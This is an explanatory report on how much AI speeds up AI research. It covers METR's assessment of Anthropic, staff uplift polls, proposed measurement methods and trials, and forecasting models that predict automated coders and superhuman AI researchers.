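METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on unpublished evidence, and not everyone on its team agreed with it. It applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can readily grade the result. METR is unsure how much of the gain carries over to messier work. News coverage such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems twice as fast, but its opening summary omitted the limit to well-specified tasks.

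### Compute, hiring and other explanations

METR's assessment is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes since October 2025 could have caused some of the acceleration. Other developers can't serve as a control group because their researchers use AI too.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the period before October 2025, which makes the later pace look faster by comparison. If the company's fastest sustained rate before AI was 20% above the average that METR used, the 1.9 falls to about 1.6 against that rate. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, but the threshold is defined relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI.

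Extra computing power was another possible explanation for the acceleration. After Mythos Preview appeared, *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) suggested that its large jump in scores might have come from an unusually big training run, in which case progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR had access to internal data and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But researchers also need compute for experiments, and more of it could speed up their work even without better AI assistants.

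Hiring is harder to exclude, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. METR examined headcount, but a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of new staff from that of better AI if both arrived at the same time. Steady hiring was already part of the earlier pace, so hiring could explain the acceleration only if the company hired faster than before or the new people were unusually productive.

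METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought AI accounted for most of the speedup, "perhaps" 80%. That figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

If progress is twice as fast and the causes multiply, an 80% share of the speedup for AI means that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure in its forecasts. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup and the same 80% share, AI's factor would be 1.2 to 2.4.

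### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

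Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. They also can't check whether progress is about to run into a shortage of compute or of good ideas. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Publishing all the evidence might not settle the question. METR found that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. But publication would have let outsiders argue for a different interpretation. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose when they depended on redacted information, although it noted that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

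Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety research before METR had reached a conclusion. The company had published figures on its compute use for one week in July, but no outsider has confirmed them.

### Staff's estimate of 12

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff used emoji to vote on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. On average, they said it made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

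Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not contradict METR's estimate of 2, because the 12 measures how fast individuals work, not how fast the company's models improve. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. The extra ideas may be worth testing but are probably less promising, on average, than the ones people would have tested anyway.

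Cotra works backwards from METR's result to the speedup in researchers' work that it implies:

1. If better algorithms provide half of normal progress and growing training compute the other half, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.
2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas formula for algorithmic progress, labour has to speed up by the square of this factor, which is 4 to 9.
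3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about 10.

This is close to the staff's 12, but the agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right, because squaring magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If AI's contribution to overall progress is between 1.2 and 2.4, the first two steps give a labour uplift of about 2 to 15.

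### Metrics for AI R&D automation

Regular measurements could make such calculations less dependent on guesses. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that cover AI's abilities, how companies use AI in research, and whether people can still oversee the work. They recommend combining the metrics because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

Staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks are among the easiest measurements to carry out. Companies could also report how many researchers they employ, how they distribute compute, and what share of their research spending goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of people. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing labour, or that chips have become more expensive or training runs have grown.

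Records of how researchers spend their time would take more effort to collect, but they would be especially useful for estimating uplift. They would show how much time people spend coding, checking AI's work and planning experiments, figures that currently have to be assumed in models like Kwa's. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations develop time-tracking software. They also want companies to measure safety and capabilities research separately, because AI may speed up one more than the other.

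Some of these numbers are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share them only with auditors or selected officials, and that governments could publish totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would reveal less about any one company, but they would also hide whether one was moving much faster than the rest.

### Could an AI company run a randomised trial?

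None of these metrics shows what researchers would have produced without AI. Chan and colleagues include randomised comparisons between people and AI among their metrics, but expect these to take much more effort than surveys. A trial that took AI away from some of a company's researchers would also reduce their output.

A company could take AI away from some researchers for a four-week trial without losing a huge amount of work. Suppose the logarithm of researchers' monthly output has a standard deviation of 1, so that someone one standard deviation above the average produces 2.7 times as much as the average researcher. A trial with 19 people in each group would then have an 80% chance of distinguishing an uplift of 4, the median in Anthropic's March poll, from an uplift of 1.6. If the true uplift is 4, each person without AI would lose three quarters of their output. Over the four weeks,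 the company would lose 57 researcher-weeks of AI-assisted work, or a little more than one person's output for a year.

A trial precise enough to tell an uplift of 2.5 from one of 2 would need about 315 people in each group, almost five times as many in total as answered the March poll. The company would also have to find a measure of research output that AI doesn't inflate, and persuade people to work without AI. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months. If such employees are out of practice at coding by hand, the trial would overstate their gain from AI.

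Interference between the groups would also be a problem, because researchers share code, results and computing power. The control group would benefit from tools that colleagues had built with AI, but would wait longer for chips if the AI group ran many more experiments. The company could reserve a fixed amount of compute for each group, though the result would then apply only to that allocation.

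Randomising early access to a new model would sacrifice less output than taking AI away, but it would measure only the gain over the previous model. Leaders might also be reluctant to withhold their best model from some employees while competitors used theirs freely.

Secrecy would hinder a trial less than it hindered METR's assessment, because a company could publish the estimated uplift, the number of participants and the method without describing any of the research. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data, and they could check how participants were assigned and how the results were analysed.

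Even a perfect trial inside one company would measure only researcher uplift. All the teams contribute to the same models, so there is no model built without AI to compare progress against. Measuring AI R&D acceleration directly would require randomising whole companies, and there are only a handful.

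## How uplift estimates enter forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters estimate AI R&D acceleration by combining estimates of uplift with a model of how research produces better AI, because nobody can measure the acceleration with a randomised trial. They need to know today's uplift, how it will grow as AI improves, and how much sooner faster researchers will produce the next improvement. Better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner, which creates a feedback loop.

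### A forecast from three numbers

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its simplest forecasting method appears in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

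The method assumes that coding uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Subtracting one leaves only the part of a developer's speed that comes from AI. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at the automated coder and d is the doubling time in months, the wait is

d × log₂[(U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1)]

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In the table, only the current uplift varies.

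| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Wait for the automated coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |

The 1.04 is METR's estimate for the new developers in its second trial. Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound because of selection. The 4 comes from Anthropic's poll about Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all research labour.

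The doubling time depends on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. If these figures are taken literally, uplift minus one doubled every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because colleagues he respects expected slower growth. The two surveys also had different respondents, and the first covered only heavy users of Claude Code.

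### The AI Futures Model

The group's full model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), includes the feedback from faster research:

1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives "effective compute", the model's measure of AI capability.
2. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, following an S-shaped curve.
3. Human and AI work on those tasks combine into total coding labour.
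4. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much it learns from each.
5. This research raises software efficiency, although each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the cycle repeats.

The model uses uplift in its second and third steps. The modellers adjust the S-shaped curve until it reproduces their estimate of today's coding uplift. The original version used METR's time horizons to decide how capable an AI had to be to automate all coding. The August 2026 version can use the growth rate of uplift instead, and the group gave this method the most weight. Time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, although the AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views.

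The model treats doubling the number of coders as about as useful as making each of them √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Trials measure speed, and squaring the measured speedup gives the equivalent number of workers. A developer who works 1.22 times as fast, like those who returned for METR's second trial, is therefore equivalent to 1.22² ≈ 1.5 developers. If a model takes the equivalent number of workers as its input, entering 1.22 will understate AI's contribution.

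### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative by Thomas Kwa that has eight. Its two main equations can be written as

dS/dt = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with capability. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β is how quickly improvements become harder to find.

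AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people work only on the rest, so uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f). Kwa assumes that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. This uplift multiplies the effective number of workers, and the small exponent α then accounts for the diminishing returns to adding workers.

Uplift minus one equals f ÷ (1 − f), the left side of the second equation. It therefore grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, which the three-number forecast also assumes. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold. With his range for v, uplift minus one initially doubles every 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end.

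Assuming an uplift of 2 instead of 1.33 triples the value of uplift minus one. That is 1.6 doublings, which would bring automation forward by 8 to 22 months at the initial growth rates. Kwa found that the starting uplift affected his forecast only modestly compared with β and v. His median forecast is that AI will be able to do 99% of AI research in 2032, but he describes his parameter values as basically educated guesses.

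### How much today's uplift matters

Suppose a milestone would take four years to reach without AI assistance. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 and compute held fixed, a researcher uplift of 1.3 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3^0.55 = 1.16, which shortens the four years to 3.5. An uplift of 3 speeds it up by a factor of 3^0.55 = 1.83, which shortens them to 2.2.

Those times assume constant uplift. If uplift minus one doubles every year, the same work takes about 2.8 years from a starting uplift of 1.3 and 1.7 years from a starting uplift of 3, a gap of 1.1 years instead of the 1.3 years with constant uplift.

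The factor of 1.83 applies to the pace of progress before AI assistance. If an uplift of 3 has already raised the pace by that factor, recent benchmark trends include the increase. A forecaster who multiplies the recent pace by 1.83 again will count the increase twice and expect the work to take only 1.2 years. Until the group corrected it in August 2026, the AI Futures Model contained a version of this mistake, because it treated the current pace of progress as what people would have achieved without AI.

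### How biases in trials affect a forecast

Selection makes forecasts underestimate the pace of AI progress, because tasks withheld from a trial lower the measured starting uplift. If more people each year refuse to work without AI, each new trial will miss more of the gain, and the estimated growth rate will also be too low.

Noise matters most when the estimate is close to 1. For METR's new developers, the confidence interval for the speed multiplier runs from 0.92 to 1.18. In the three-number forecast, the upper end gives a wait of 34 months, but the lower end gives no date because uplift minus one is negative, and doubling a negative number never reaches 19.

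Exaggerated self-reports make the starting value too high and the forecast too fast. Kokotajlo argues that they distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration changes over time. That holds if people always report twice the true value of uplift minus one, since the doubling time is unaffected. But if they always report 1.2 times their true uplift, Anthropic's reported values of 1.25 and 4 correspond to true values of 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus one has grown 56-fold rather than the reported 12-fold. The forecast would then start too high but grow too slowly.

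Uplift on new tasks can overstate both the level and the growth of value uplift. When AI went from making the engineer's pull requests twice as fast to making them five times as fast, her uplift on new tasks minus one rose fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, while her value uplift minus one tripled. If that change took a year, uplift minus one would double every 6 months by the first measure and every 7.6 months by the second.

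Forecasters who treat an old trial's result as current start from the wrong uplift. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, it grows 5.3-fold in a year, so an uplift of 1.2 becomes about 2.1. Forecasters can correct for this by dating the result to when people did the work. However, age explains little of the gap between METR's estimate of 1.04 and Kokotajlo's of 2, because six months of growth at this rate would raise 1.04 only to 1.09.

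### Reactions to the 2025 slowdown

METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers seems to have affected forecasts mostly by making people distrust self-reports. Greenblatt (2025) based his revised expectations on benchmarks in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, weeks after METR's finding. He had thought models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then. They hadn't, although time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically.

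In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median date for full coding automation three to five years later than in its *AI 2027* model. It attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI assistance before full automation. The modeled effect shrank mainly because the group corrected the earlier model, which left out diminishing returns to research and had a bug that exaggerated uplift in the years before full automation. The group cited METR's trial as evidence that people overestimate their own gains.

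In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also lowered their estimate of early-2025 uplift. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Across all their quantitative predictions, progress had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%.

Forecasts soon moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that between January and April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reasons were faster growth in time horizons and his impression of Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

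### Reactions to the November 2026 assessment

METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before changed forecasts much more. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speedup to AI, which came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

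All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They reached their new forecast by comparing several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
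|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in uplift gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

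The February date is the least reliable. Few simulations reached a speedup of 1.7 by November, and in those that did, AI usually already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September. Keeping only simulations that also had a speedup of 1.2 in May gives a later date. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had been wrong, so the simulations that match the evidence may do so for the wrong reasons.

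Others were also surprised. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who thought the result should not have surprised anyone. Earlier in the year, Todd had doubted that more productive researchers explained Anthropic's recent jump in capability, but in November he extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and concluded that near-full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, by 2030.

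Cotra calculated that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work about ten times as fast. She wrote that if further improvements in AI kept increasing that speedup, the "naive extrapolation" would lead to superintelligence within a year.

Whether acceleration compounds like this depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before AI, and the pace doubles again after an amount of progress that would have taken two years at the old rate. At the faster pace, that takes one year. If every later doubling needs the same amount of progress, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the pace grows without limit within two years. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much progress as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third takes 19, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

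Cotra called her tenfold figure "very uncertain", and she had not seen the unredacted assessment. She also derived the figure from METR's estimate of overall progress, so it does not independently support the extrapolation. Only a separate measurement of how much faster researchers work could test the extrapolation.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that forecasters were reacting too quickly. He argues that METR's assessment is evidence about the automation of AI research and leaves open whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People who expect slower progress often think that AI will lack data in other fields. He also considers extra computing power for experiments a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, a forecast that attributes most of the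 acceleration to AI will overestimate how much AI speeds up further AI progress.

### Which results would change forecasters' minds

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out which evidence would change people's forecasts. Eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. Tripling meant that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

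The median answer was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Learning that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks would have given them little new information, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The pilot covered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress became three or even ten times as fast. Better uplift estimates might therefore resolve part of the disagreement about speed, but little of the disagreement about its effects. METR considers the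 results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some participants seem to have interpreted the questions differently.

### How much weight trials deserve

Uplift may not rise smoothly towards full automation. If people have to spend a tenth of the original time checking every task, uplift can't exceed a factor of 10, however good the AI becomes. Once the checks are unnecessary, the tasks need no human time at all. A trial just before that point would show little sign of the coming change. A reader of the August update similarly objected that an AI can greatly speed up programmers and still be unable to do anything without them.

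Benchmarks also measure AI's abilities more directly than trials do, and researchers can run them on a new model within days. Trials take months, exclude many of the most enthusiastic users, and have mostly studied people outside AI companies using public models. A trend in benchmark scores, supported by interviews and internal data, changed forecasts more than any other evidence in November 2026.

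Nobody knows what benchmark result corresponds to full automation. Kokotajlo's change in the required time horizon from three years to one was a judgement, and Kwa found that one assumption about how time horizons grow could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The required uplift is less ambiguous. Kokotajlo's simple forecast uses an uplift of 20 and the full model gives 32, a difference of only 3.5 months at his doubling time.

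Uplift trials can also detect acceleration that begins before AI can replace researchers. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of such early acceleration.

Forecasters would learn most from a series of trials. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if he had a good study every six months, and METR lists repeated uplift studies as one way to estimate v. Suppose two trials a year apart found uplifts of 1.5 and 2.5. The gain above 1 would have tripled, which is a doubling time of 7.6 months. If that growth continued, uplift would reach 20 about 28 months after the second trial. If both trials had measured only half of the true gain, the doubling time would be the same, but uplift would reach 20 about 7.6 months sooner.
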